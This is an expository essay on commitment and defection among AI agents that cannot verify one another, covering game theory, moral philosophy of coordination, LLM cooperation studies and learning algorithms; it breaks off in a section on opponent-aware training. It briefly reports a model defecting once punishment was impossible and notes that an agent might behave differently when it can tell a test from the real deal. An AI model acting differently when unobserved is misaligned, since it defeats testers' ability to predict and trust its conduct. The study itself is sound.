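# Commitment and defection among learning agents that cannot verify each other's commitments

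## Games, learned agents and promises that cannot be checked

A commitment problem arises when several parties would all gain from an agreement but none can be sure the others will keep it. People have long handled such problems with contracts, deposits, reputations and courts. AI agents, programs that act for a person or company with little supervision, now face them too when they negotiate, buy and trade. The other party may be another AI agent with its own objective. Each can say it will cooperate, but whether that promise can be relied on depends on what the other side can check and on what happens to an agent that breaks its word.

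Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. The payoff measures how well an outcome serves that player's objective. That objective need not be selfish. Two agents raising money for different charities can run into the same problems as two agents raising money for themselves.

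### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play the same small game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, and the game takes its name from that story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) also has a version with caps, which makes the numbers easier to see. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better. Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Suppose each values the cap in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 2. Without seeing the other's choice, each must either give the cap away (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Bill's payoff comes first in each cell:

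| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Call these the standard payoffs. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave language models a dilemma with exactly the same numbers. Four comparisons settle what each player does best:

- If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.
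- If Rose defects, Bill gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.
- If Bill cooperates, Rose gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.
- If Bill defects, Rose gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

Whatever the other player does, a player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating. But if both defect, each scores 1, when each could have scored 2 by cooperating.

An action is a *best response* if it gives the player the best outcome by their own objective, given what the others do. In symbols, $a_i$ is a best response to the others' actions $a_{-i}$ if $u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge u_i(b, a_{-i})$ for every action $b$ open to player $i$, where $u_i$ is that player's payoff. One action *strictly dominates* another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. Mutual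 defection is the only equilibrium in the table, because either player would gain by switching actions at 2, 2, Bill would at 0, 3, and Rose would at 3, 0.

Dominance is a stronger result than equilibrium alone, because it makes beliefs about the other player irrelevant. In the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues also use, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Investing yields 10 rather than 6 if the partner will share, but 0 rather than 4 if the partner will not, so the investor benefits from a reliable forecast. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a forecast alone does not change a player's best choice. Even if Bill could foresee that Rose will hand over her cap, he would still do better to keep his. Verification alone therefore cannot produce cooperation. It helps only where one player's action depends on what the other does or has committed to do.

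### Playing again

Repetition is the oldest way to create that dependence. If the same two players meet again, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, which game theorists call direct reciprocity. The best-known rule for doing this is tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's previous move. If each round is followed by another with probability $p$, a player who always cooperates against tit-for-tat can expect a total of $2/(1-p)$. A player who always defects gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of $3 + p/(1-p)$. Cooperating gives the higher total when $p$ is above one half. At 0.8, the value Tewolde and colleagues chose, the totals are 10 for cooperating and 7 for defecting. Cooperation depends on the players not knowing which round will be the last. If both know that it is round ten, neither can be punished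 for defecting in that round, so both defect. Cooperating in round nine then can't change what happens in round ten, so both defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

None of this makes cooperation certain, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game goes on. How well a strategy does also depends heavily on the strategies it plays against. Tit-for-tat won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's famous computer tournaments, but it came only fourteenth of fifty in a later one on similar terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

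### Promises and commitment devices

When a game has only one round, the players cannot reward or punish each other later, so they can only talk. Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they cost nothing to send, bind nobody, and cannot be verified by a court. Cheap talk can help two friends who mainly want to spend the evening together, because once one of them names a place, neither gains by going elsewhere. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, the message "I will cooperate" does not change the payoffs. Rose's best response is to defect whether or not she believes Bill, and Bill still earns one point more by defecting after he sends the message. Since he would send it whatever he planned to do, Rose learns nothing from it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) concludes that no improvement in communication or understanding would help here, because neither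 player lacks any information about the game. They lack a way to bind themselves.

A commitment device supplies one. "Soft" devices change the payoffs. Suppose each player deposits 1.5 points with a third party, who keeps the deposit of anyone who defects. A lone defector then ends up with 1.5 instead of 3, and mutual defection leaves each player with −0.5. Cooperating is now the dominant action, because it is better both when the other player cooperates (2 against 1.5) and when the other player defects (0 against −0.5). "Hard" devices remove an action altogether, as when an invading army burns its boats so it cannot retreat.

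Dafoe and colleagues sort commitments along two further lines. A unilateral commitment needs only the agent that makes it, while a multilateral one takes effect when several parties consent. An unconditional commitment is to a fixed action, and a conditional one makes the action depend on what others do or on some event. Everyday life has all four combinations:

- **Unilateral and unconditional:** a large store signs up early for a new shopping centre, and smaller shops follow.
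- **Unilateral and conditional:** a donor makes a binding pledge to match whatever others give.
- **Multilateral and unconditional:** two flatmates sign a joint lease, and each then owes the rent whatever the other does.
- **Multilateral and conditional:** a contract of sale obliges the buyer to pay only if the goods arrive as described.

In the one-shot dilemma, a unilateral promise secures cooperation only if it is conditional. If Bill binds himself unconditionally to give up his cap, Rose keeps hers and he ends up with 0. If he binds himself to give it up if and only if she gives up hers, she gets 2 by giving hers up and 1 by keeping it, so she cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues think that unilateral conditional commitments are much harder to construct, probably because they bind an agent to a more complex pattern of behaviour. But several of them together can serve the same purpose as a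 treaty. For example, under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise.

A conditional commitment also needs some way to make the action depend on the condition. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens first has no reason to return the favour once his own harvest is in. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, and both lose their crops. A binding promise to help if and only if the neighbour has helped would save both harvests, and it would be easy to carry out because the farmer making it would see whether his neighbour had helped. When both parties must act at once, neither can observe the other's action first, so each commitment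 has to refer to the other commitment. Such commitments can be impossible to satisfy together. For example, if Bill commits to doing the same as Rose and Rose commits to doing the opposite of Bill, no pair of actions satisfies both. One response to this difficulty is to use programs that read each other's source code, and another is to use contracts and mediators.

The other side must also know about the commitment and believe it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that an actor makes a commitment by binding itself so that going back is impossible or would leave it worse off, and that the commitment is *credible* when others believe the actor will follow through. If Rose has never heard of Bill's conditional pledge, or doesn't believe it, she keeps her cap and so does he. Credibility matters as much for threats as for promises. The Soviet Union,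 for example, meant its Perimeter system to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders could no longer order one.

### What is different about learned agents

Conitzer and Oesterheld note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that AI agents are in some ways unlike the agents that game theory has traditionally studied. For commitments, the main difference is that many AI agents are *learned agents*, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards, and nobody can simply read their rule of action off their design. Tit-for-tat can be stated in a sentence, but a neural network is a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a person who has the whole list still does not know when the network will cooperate. Researchers have trained networks to play the repeated dilemma, and one of these would have outscored tit-for-tat in either of Axelrod's tournaments. But the Stanford Encyclopedia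 of Philosophy calls such trained strategies "rather opaque", because it is hard to work out what one would do at a given moment.

One neural network cannot easily inspect another. If two networks each read the other's weights, at least one must take an input at least as large as itself, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) lists this among the reasons why full transparency has not worked for neural networks, along with the rarity of full transparency in the real world.

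A network with frozen weights resembles a committed agent, since training has fixed how it responds to its inputs, whether or not the response benefits it at the time. But its partners cannot tell what it will do, and its owner can replace it overnight.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) shows how much depends on training. In the study, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, mostly over ten rounds. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and strategic depth, but in cooperation games their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Opus played only against fixed strategies, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But the gap remains in the rounds just after the opponent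 cooperated, when GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1 per cent of the time and Opus 92.8 per cent. The developer's identity predicted cooperation better than size or reasoning ability did, but it did not predict how the developer's next version would behave. Among OpenAI's small models the rate fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5 per cent (GPT-5 Nano), while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

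Instructions and setting also affect cooperation. When Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in one-shot dilemmas, the recent models defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), which used games of several rounds, most models cooperated more than people did. People cooperated in 56.1 per cent of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when the experimenters shuffled partners, roughly as direct reciprocity predicts. The model Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, and Phi's cooperation rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent when partners were shuffled. The prospect of repayment therefore probably does not explain why these models cooperated.

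A learned agent may also play against a copy of itself. Software is cheap to duplicate, and Hammond and colleagues note that a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. If two copies receive the same input and use no randomness, they choose the same action, so only the 2, 2 and 1, 1 cells are possible. The definition of a best response holds the other agent's action fixed, so it ignores this link. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should take the link into account when it chooses.

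Current models handle this erratically. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models that they were playing either "another AI agent" or themselves. In each of twenty rounds, two players could put up to ten points into a common pot, and each point returned only 0.8 to its giver. When both players were instructed to be selfish, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each gave about three points more per round if told they were playing themselves. When both were instructed to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o gave 2.3 points less in that case and Sonnet 4 gave 0.4 less. No model in this experiment actually played itself. When Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders in each round and stopped asking for reasons, nearly all the differences shrank to under a point, so a partner could hardly rely on them.

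### Intention, ability and conduct

Verifying another agent's commitment could mean checking what that agent intends, what it is able to do, or what it did. Two distinctions from Hammond and colleagues suggest treating these as separate. They observe that an actor may fail to do its part because of its incentives or because of incompetence, and they distinguish monitoring what an agent has done from predicting what it will do.

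Conduct is usually the easiest of these to check. The deposit scheme requires checking only conduct, provided that someone can see afterwards who defected and can still collect the deposit. A reputation also requires a stable identity to which the record belongs. Without one, an owner can escape a bad record by deleting the agent and starting another, or benefit from a good record that no longer applies by swapping in a new version under the old name.

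Even a sincere promise is unreliable if the agent isn't able to do what it promised. For a hard commitment, it matters more that the agent is unable to do anything else, and the other party has to know this. If an army burns its boats to show that it can't retreat, its enemy has to know that the boats really burned and that there were no others.

Intention is the hardest to check. For a learned agent, it can mean simply the action that the agent's policy (its rule for turning situations into actions) will produce in the case at hand, without implying any inner resolve. Past conduct is weak evidence of this when the situation changes. In Affonso's ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when no punishment could follow. A complete record of the first nine rounds would have given a partner little warning.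 Testing the same model beforehand on a simulated last round would have been more informative, and this kind of test is possible with software in a way that it is not with people. Even then, the tester has to know that the tested agent is the one that will take part in the deal, and that it will not act differently because it can tell the test from the deal.

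## Two people, two buttons: when everyone meets the objective and the result is still bad

Finding out what somebody else will do can matter even when both parties want exactly the same thing. The philosopher Donald Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagined two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other's choice. Both want the world to go as well as possible, so each cell of the table needs only one number, the value of the result:

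| | Poof pushes | Poof holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff holds back** | 0 | 6 |

Regan was examining act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if nothing else the person could have done would have had better consequences in the circumstances. He took no position on which consequences are good, so his argument covers any objective that people share. The circumstances include whatever the other person does, which gives these verdicts:

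- If both push, the result is 10. Had either held back alone, it would have been 0, so each acted rightly.
- If only one pushes, the result is 0. The one who pushed could have had 6 by holding back, and the other could have had 10 by pushing, so neither acted rightly.
- If neither pushes, the result is 6. Had either pushed alone, it would have been 0, so each acted rightly.

In the last case, both people fully meet their shared objective, but the outcome is four units worse than they could have achieved. Both people pushing is a Nash equilibrium, and so is neither pushing. The principle does not favour one over the other, which is why Regan calls act-utilitarianism "indeterminate".

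The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended act-utilitarianism by arguing, roughly, that both should obviously push, because two rational people of goodwill who each know the other to be so would act as if they had planned it together. Regan agrees that pushing is obvious but denies that act-utilitarianism makes it so. If Poof holds back, for whatever reason, the principle requires Whiff to hold back too. It also does not help to argue that the two are in identical positions, must therefore do the same thing, and so should both push. Regan changes the values to 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does, so that the best result requires them to act differently even though their positions are still identical.

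### Why judging acts alone is not enough

In Regan's usage, people *satisfy* a theory when they do what it requires, not when they merely try to or accept the theory. He wanted a theory to have two properties. The first is that if everyone satisfies it, they produce the best result that any pattern of behaviour could produce. The buttons example shows that act-utilitarianism lacks this property. The second is *adaptability*, which means that the people who satisfy the theory, whoever and however many they are, produce the best result they can as a group, given what the rest do.

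Adaptability is the more demanding property. If Whiff and Poof both follow the rule "do your part in the pattern that would be best if everyone joined in", they get 10. But if Poof holds back and Whiff follows the rule alone, Whiff pushes and gets 0 when he could have had 6. Act-utilitarianism has the opposite fault, since a lone follower always does the best he can, but two followers may get 6 instead of 10.

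Regan proved that no theory that judges only outward acts can avoid both faults. Whether Whiff satisfies such a theory depends on whether he pushes, not on his motives or how he decided. The proof supposes that some such theory, T, is also adaptable.

1. Let Poof hold back. T must accept at least one of Whiff's two acts, or it would require the impossible.
2. Pushing cannot be acceptable. Whiff would then satisfy T while producing 0, although he could have produced 6.
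3. So holding back is what T requires of Whiff. Because T judges only outward acts, holding back is also enough to satisfy it.
4. By the same reasoning, if Whiff holds back, Poof satisfies T by holding back.
5. Now let both hold back. Both satisfy T, and together they produce 6 when they could have produced 10. So T is not adaptable after all.

The proof depends on the word "enough" in step 3. A theory escapes the proof if it requires something besides holding back that two people who both hold back cannot both do. Regan's joke example is a rule that anyone who holds back must think of a higher number than the other person is thinking of. At most one of them can do that, so they can never both satisfy the rule while ending up at 6. A more sensible-looking addition is to give Whiff and Poof each an infallible method for identifying the act that act-utilitarianism requires. This fails because,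 if both were going to hold back, the method would identify holding back as the required act for each of them.

### Cooperating with whoever else is cooperating

Regan's own proposal, co-operative utilitarianism, adds a requirement about how people regard one another. Each person should "co-operate, with whoever else is co-operating", to produce the best results possible given what everyone else does. In outline, each person must:

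1. be ready to take part in a joint effort;
2. identify the others who are willing and able to take part;
3. work out what everybody else will do;
4. find the best plan for the willing group in view of that;
5. carry out his or her own part.

If Poof is unwilling, Whiff finds that he is a group of one, so he holds back and secures 6. If both satisfy the theory, each correctly identifies the other as willing, and since the best plan is for both to push, they do so and get 10. If both satisfy the theory, they cannot both hold back, because at least one would have to be unwilling or mistaken about the other or the plan.

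The outline was hard to fill in. Suppose Poof is willing but miscalculates, and thinks the best plan is for Whiff alone to push. Whiff follows all five steps correctly, pushes, and gets 0. So Whiff has to check Poof's reasoning as well as his willingness. But Poof must also check Whiff's reasoning and may make a mistake in doing so, so Whiff must check Poof's checking, and so on without end. A single step in which each checks whether the other is performing that same step correctly would be circular.

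In Regan's solution, everyone starts by treating all the others as possible partners. Each person rules out those who have made mistakes at earlier steps, works out the plan again for those who remain, and checks whether they are all stopping there. If any of them is repeating the process, he repeats it too, so nobody acts while a partner could still make a new mistake. Regan proves that this procedure takes a finite number of steps and is adaptable. He also concedes that it does not determine the round at which they all stop, so the theory alone can't fully explain how they stop together.

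Whiff needs to know that Poof is willing, has reasoned correctly and will act on his own conclusions, which are matters of intention and ability. He does not need a separate forecast that Poof will push. For Regan, how Whiff comes to know this does not affect whether he satisfies the theory. He can rely on past experience, direct observation or even a lucky guess, as long as his belief is correct. The theory therefore specifies what people must verify about one another but gives them no way to verify it. Programs that read each other's source code are one attempt to provide a way.

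### When identification fails or costs too much

Regan expected readers to protest that nobody could go through all this before every moral decision. He replied that in practice people should take shortcuts, just as act-utilitarians use rules of thumb. They can make a reasonable guess about who is willing, what the others will do and which plan is best, and then act on it. With only two buttons, this takes little more than common sense. In a large group, such as the taxpayers of a country, people only need to estimate how many in each position are willing, not identify them by name. People who take these shortcuts often won't satisfy the theory, and then its guarantee doesn't apply.

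Sometimes correct identification is impossible. In one of Regan's cases, Whiff acts first, and Poof becomes unwilling if Whiff believes Poof is willing, and willing if Whiff believes the reverse. Whiff's belief is false either way, so he cannot satisfy the theory. Regan admitted that this was troublesome, though he thought such cases were rare. He considered requiring people to satisfy the theory only where possible, but that would give up adaptability in these cases.

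Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, raises a broader version of the objection, which he credits to a review of Regan's book. A small child may be able to push a button but lack the concepts needed to form a belief about the best joint plan. If people only have duties they are able to fulfill, the child has no duty to form that belief, yet Regan's theory requires it. Regan had argued that having difficulty finding the right belief is different from being unable to hold it, which is a fair answer for a puzzled adult but not for the child.

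Using the procedure may also do more harm than good. It takes time and mental effort, and the gain from the best plan may be small. Regan even imagined a mad telepath who will bomb Macy's department store if he detects Whiff using it. The theory still counts as adaptable only because the definition of adaptability includes the consequences of the acts people choose but not those of the procedure they use to choose them. According to Portmore, Regan was prepared to accept this. If a theory requires anything beyond outward acts, someone could punish people for meeting that requirement, and Regan argued that no theory could guarantee the best result once all consequences count. Portmore replies that a theory could at least require the procedure only when using it does more good than harm.

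Under Portmore's alternative, attitude-consequentialism, people's basic duty is to have the attitudes, such as desires and intentions, that they have decisive reason to have, so far as they are capable of them. Their duties to act follow from that. He renames the pair Coop and Uncoop and supposes that a letter C appears on the forehead of anyone who wants everybody to cooperate. Coop will push if and only if he knows that Uncoop wants to cooperate. Uncoop doesn't want to, so no C appears on his forehead and neither pushes. Under act-utilitarianism, Uncoop does nothing wrong, because Coop is not going to push. Portmore disagrees, since Uncoop could have brought about the 10 by wanting to cooperate and pushing. On his account, Uncoop should therefore want cooperation and push. Coop can do nothing about Uncoop, so he should treat him like a hurricane, predicting his course and making the best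 of it.

This avoids the telepath and the child, but it depends heavily on the letter C. The letter is a perfect, effortless test of intention, which is why Coop acts differently when Uncoop's wishes change. Without the letters, Coop could not know that Uncoop had changed his mind, so he would still hold back. Uncoop would then do best to hold back too, however well-meaning he had become.

### Rightness for each and rightness for all

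In the draft paper *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) thought Regan's elaborate theory was unnecessary, because act-utilitarians could simply add that people *together* act rightly only if they produce the best outcome they together could. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each acts rightly, but together they act wrongly. This is no more contradictory than several people being weak individually but strong together. Parfit pictured the outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. Two people who both hold back stand on a lower peak, where any step either takes alone leads downhill and only a joint move can reach the summit.

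The extra sentence lets us judge what people did, but it doesn't help them decide what to do. For that, Parfit turned from *objective* rightness, which depends on all the facts, to *subjective* rightness, which depends on what people have reason to believe. The two can differ. Suppose ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, with equal chances of either, and the water is rising. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second saves all ten if they are in shaft B and none if they are in shaft A. Closing the third saves nine in either case. The rescuers should close the third gate, even though they know that closing one of the others would save all ten.

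The same reasoning gives Whiff a definite answer. If he thinks Poof will push with probability $q$, pushing has an expected value of $10q$ and holding back has one of $6(1-q)$, so pushing is better whenever $q$ is above 3/8. Parfit points out that a 50% chance is therefore enough. Whiff usually has reason to think the chance is higher, because the best outcome stands out and each can expect the other to aim for it. Egoists whose interests coincide can reason in the same way. However, the option that stands out need not be the best. Suppose two rescuers who cannot communicate will save ten lives if they meet at either of two places, and nine if they meet at a third. The obvious choice is the third place, since it is the only one that saves nine.

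Parfit's remedy depends on good evidence. Suppose a credible joker has told Whiff and Poof, separately, that the other will hold back. Holding back is then subjectively right for both, and they get 6. Parfit blames the joker rather than the theory, and argues that people who ignored such evidence would lose more often than they gained. This is hard to fault as practical advice, but it doesn't give Regan the guarantee he wanted, that people who do as their theory requires will produce the best result open to them. Regan can offer that guarantee only because he counts anyone with a false belief about a partner as having failed to satisfy the theory.

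### Reasons that come from the group

In *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, Woodard (2003) discusses a game with the same numbers, called High-Low. A person has an *individual-based* reason to do something because of the consequences of that one act. To find such reasons, Whiff holds Poof's act fixed and compares the cells in a single column of the table. He never compares 10 with 6, because those cells lie on a diagonal. He has to compare patterns of action by both people to see that 10 is better. He then has a *group-based* reason to push, because pushing is his part in the best thing the two of them could do. Woodard thinks most people already accept something similar about their own lives. Refusing one cigarette makes sense as part of giving up smoking, even if a single cigarette would make hardly any difference.

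Under Regan's theory, people should join only with those who are willing. Woodard rejects that limit, using a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George is a newly qualified chemist with a family to support, and his only job offer is in chemical weapons research. If he refuses, an equally capable chemist will take the job, so his refusal will hurt his family without slowing the research. Woodard thinks it would still be rational for George to refuse, because refusing is his part in a general boycott that chemists could carry out, even though most won't. On this view, the unwillingness of others usually weakens a group-based reason but doesn't remove it. Whiff would still have some reason to push beside an unwilling Poof, but the loss of 6 would presumably outweigh it.

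Woodard counts only patterns of action that the members of the group could carry out if they chose, in response to the worry that people could justify almost anything by pointing to a pattern that will never happen. He compares this with a smoker who still treats quitting as an option even though she predicts a relapse. The comparison is imperfect, since her prediction depends partly on her own decision, while Poof's conduct does not depend on Whiff's. Woodard grants the difference but thinks it irrelevant to what the group's options are. He also admits that his principle may give people reasons to join in a very large number of group actions, and he leaves open whether it needs a further condition. He offers no formula for weighing the two kinds of reason, so his account is more useful for explaining why George is torn than for predicting what somebody like George will do.

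### When each has a separate objective

Whiff and Poof share an objective, whereas Bill and Rose, with their caps and the standard payoffs, each have their own. That changes what a best response involves:

| | Buttons (one shared value) | Caps (each counts only his or her own payoff) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Best response if the other cooperates** | Cooperate (push) | Defect |
| **Best response if the other does not** | Hold back | Defect |
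| **Nash equilibria** | Both push, or neither does | Both defect |

With the buttons, the objective of doing one's best given what the other does allows either the good result or the bad one. With the caps, the same objective requires defection. Better information about Poof can lead Whiff to the outcome worth 10, but better information about Rose doesn't change Bill's best choice. The trouble comes from Bill and Rose having separate objectives. If both cared about the sum of their payoffs, that sum would be 4 if both cooperated, 3 if only one did, and 2 if neither did, so each would add a point by cooperating, whatever the other did.

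Regan also considers selfishness, assuming that self-interest directs each person to hold back whatever the other does. If Poof is selfish, Whiff cannot cooperate with him, even if Whiff is willing, and does best to hold back. If Poof is selfish but confused and pushes by mistake, they get 10, but Regan does not count this as cooperation, which for him requires a shared goal and correct beliefs about each other. He concedes that this definition may be too narrow for two prisoners who both resist the temptation to confess. David Gauthier tries to extend the idea to people with separate objectives through his "constrained maximisers", self-interested people who keep bargains with those they expect to do the same.

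### Three standards of compliance

An agent can meet its objective by defecting, so saying that it "complied" means little unless we name the standard. Suppose Bill promises to give Rose his cap, she hands hers over, and he keeps both. He has met his own objective, because he gets 3 instead of 2, but he has broken his announced commitment. Whether he has also broken an outside rule is a separate question. If the two had signed an enforceable contract to swap caps, he has. An outside rule can also count against keeping a promise. If two shopkeepers have promised each other to keep prices high, the one who cuts prices breaks a promise but does what competition law is meant to encourage.

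Agents can have different excuses for breaking a promise. Suppose Whiff and Poof promise each other to push their buttons, and then neither does. Each has broken a promise but done the best thing available given what the other did, and Regan says that in an important sense there may be no ground for criticising the individual behaviour of either. Whiff's excuse depends on Poof also not pushing, whereas Bill has an excuse whatever Rose does, because defecting is his dominant action.

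The wording of a promise also matters. Suppose Whiff and Poof each promise to push if and only if the other pushes. If neither pushes, both have kept their promises and met their shared objective, but the result is still 6. To rule that out, each promise would have to depend on the other person's willingness or commitment to push, not only on whether the other pushes.

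## Agents trained on their own reward: when learning leads to defection and when to cooperation

Bill can see from the payoff table that keeping his cap gives him a higher payoff. A learning agent may never see such a table. It plays many rounds, and training makes the choices that earned more points more likely. Whether the agent learns to defect depends largely on what the training method compares those points with.

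### Low regret means little cooperation

One common standard for learning agents is *regret*. It measures how much more an agent would have earned by repeating the best single action in every round, if the others' choices had stayed as they were. Suppose the agent chose $a_t$ in round $t$ and its partner chose $b_t$. After $T$ rounds the agent's regret is

$$R(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, b_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t).$$

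A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average regret, $R(T)/T$, goes to zero as the game goes on.

Under the standard payoffs, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. "Always defect" is therefore the best fixed action against any sequence of choices, and the agent's regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. An agent that cooperated in 300 of 1,000 rounds has a regret of 300, or 0.3 a round. Average regret equals the cooperation rate, so if one goes to zero, the other does too. In other versions of the dilemma, the gain from defecting may depend on the partner's choice, but it is always positive, so the cooperation rate still goes to zero if average regret does.

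Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret method, shows how this happens. The agent keeps a weight for each action and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round it multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is what that action would have earned against the partner's actual choice and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Defecting would have earned 1 point more than cooperating in every round, whatever the partner did. If the weights start equal, the probability of cooperating after $t$ rounds is therefore $1/(1+e^{\eta t})$. With $\eta$ at 0.1, it falls from 50 per cent to 27 per cent after ten rounds and to under 1 per cent after fifty, whether the partner cooperates or defects.

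### Counting the partner's reaction

The assumption that does the work is that the partner's choices stay fixed. That is reasonable if the agent is forecasting the weather, which takes no notice of forecasts. It is wrong about tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's previous move. *Policy regret*, which *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) introduced under that name, instead compares the agent's score with what a fixed action would have earned once the partner had reacted to it. Over 1,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, the two measures give opposite verdicts:

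| Agent's play | Points earned | Regret | Policy regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1,002 | 0 | 998 |

The regret of 1,000 in the top row is calculated as if tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating while the agent defected throughout and earned 3,000 points. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that this kind of conflict can be unavoidable, by constructing an opponent against which any play that does well by one measure must do badly by the other.

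An agent can't always achieve low policy regret. A partner with unlimited memory might punish a single early move forever, and the agent would find out too late. If the partner's memory is short, the agent can repeat the same action for a batch of rounds longer than that memory and compare batches instead of single rounds. Against tit-for-tat, twenty rounds of defection after a spell of cooperation earn 22 points, and twenty rounds of cooperation after a spell of defection earn 38, so an agent that compares these totals can learn that cooperation earns more.

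Minimising policy regret removes the pressure to defect but doesn't create pressure to cooperate. If two agents both use multiplicative weights, each will drift into defection whatever the other does. Neither could have done better by cooperating, so both have low policy regret as well as low regret. Arora and colleagues prove a general version of this for *stable* no-regret algorithms, whose choices change little on average when the partner's last few moves are altered. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues object in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) that this stability rules out most of the reactions that matter. Their own measure, repeated policy regret, compares the agent's play with whole strategies, such as tit-for-tat, instead of fixed actions. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that minimise ordinary regret end up with 0.2 points each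 per round. Two that play tit-for-tat get 0.6 each and also have low repeated policy regret. But two agents that always defect would have low repeated policy regret too, because defecting is the best reply to a partner who always defects.

An agent's "own objective" depends on which standard the training designer chooses. The same record of cooperation with tit-for-tat fails one standard and fully meets another. The choice also matters legally, because one proposed test for collusion among pricing algorithms uses calibrated regret, a measure related to ordinary regret.

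### Simple learners compared with people

Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method, takes future points into account. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation, such as "we both cooperated last time", and a column for each action. Each entry estimates the total future points from taking that action in that situation, with later points counting for less. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest entry and sometimes tries one at random. It then adjusts that action's entry towards the points it received plus the estimated value of the new situation. If defection regularly leads to rounds of punishment, the entry for defection falls.

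Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, tested Q-learning agents in the repeated dilemmas that economists use in laboratory experiments with people. They combined three rewards for mutual cooperation, four discount factors (the weight on future points) and three lengths of memory, and they ran new sessions with people where earlier experiments had left gaps. Both the algorithms and people cooperated more when the reward for cooperation was larger and when future points had more weight. The algorithms cooperated only where cooperation could be an equilibrium. They cooperated more where it was also *risk-dominant*, which roughly means that cooperating is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Where rewards and discount factors were low, the algorithms never cooperated, while people occasionally did.

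People and the algorithms differed more in their strategies than in what led them to cooperate. People who cooperate mostly use tit-for-tat or "grim trigger", which stops cooperating after a defection. The algorithms also learned tit-for-tat but hardly ever grim trigger. Many learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if and only if both players made the same choice in the previous round. Two such agents recover quickly from a mistake, since one stray defection leads to a round of mutual defection and then back to cooperation. Others learned a previously undocumented rule, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two agents with this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which would earn each an average of 1.5 under the standard payoffs.

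A person who expects an algorithm to punish and forgive as people do may therefore misjudge it, even if it cooperates about as often as people do overall. The experiment doesn't show how much the person would lose by this mistake, because people and algorithms never played each other. The researchers also tested ChatGPT. It cooperated about as much as people did at middling rewards and discount factors, but changing either had no significant effect on how much it cooperated.

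### Training that aims at the partner's learning

A partner that learns can also react more slowly, by changing how it tends to play in later games in response to what the agent does today. Ordinary training ignores this. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two agents' parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the first agent shifts $\theta_1$ to raise its expected score $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, treating $\theta_2$ as fixed. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). A LOLA agent works out the step $\Delta\theta_2$ that its partner is about to take in training and tries to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$ instead. Because $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, the agent can steer what its partner learns.

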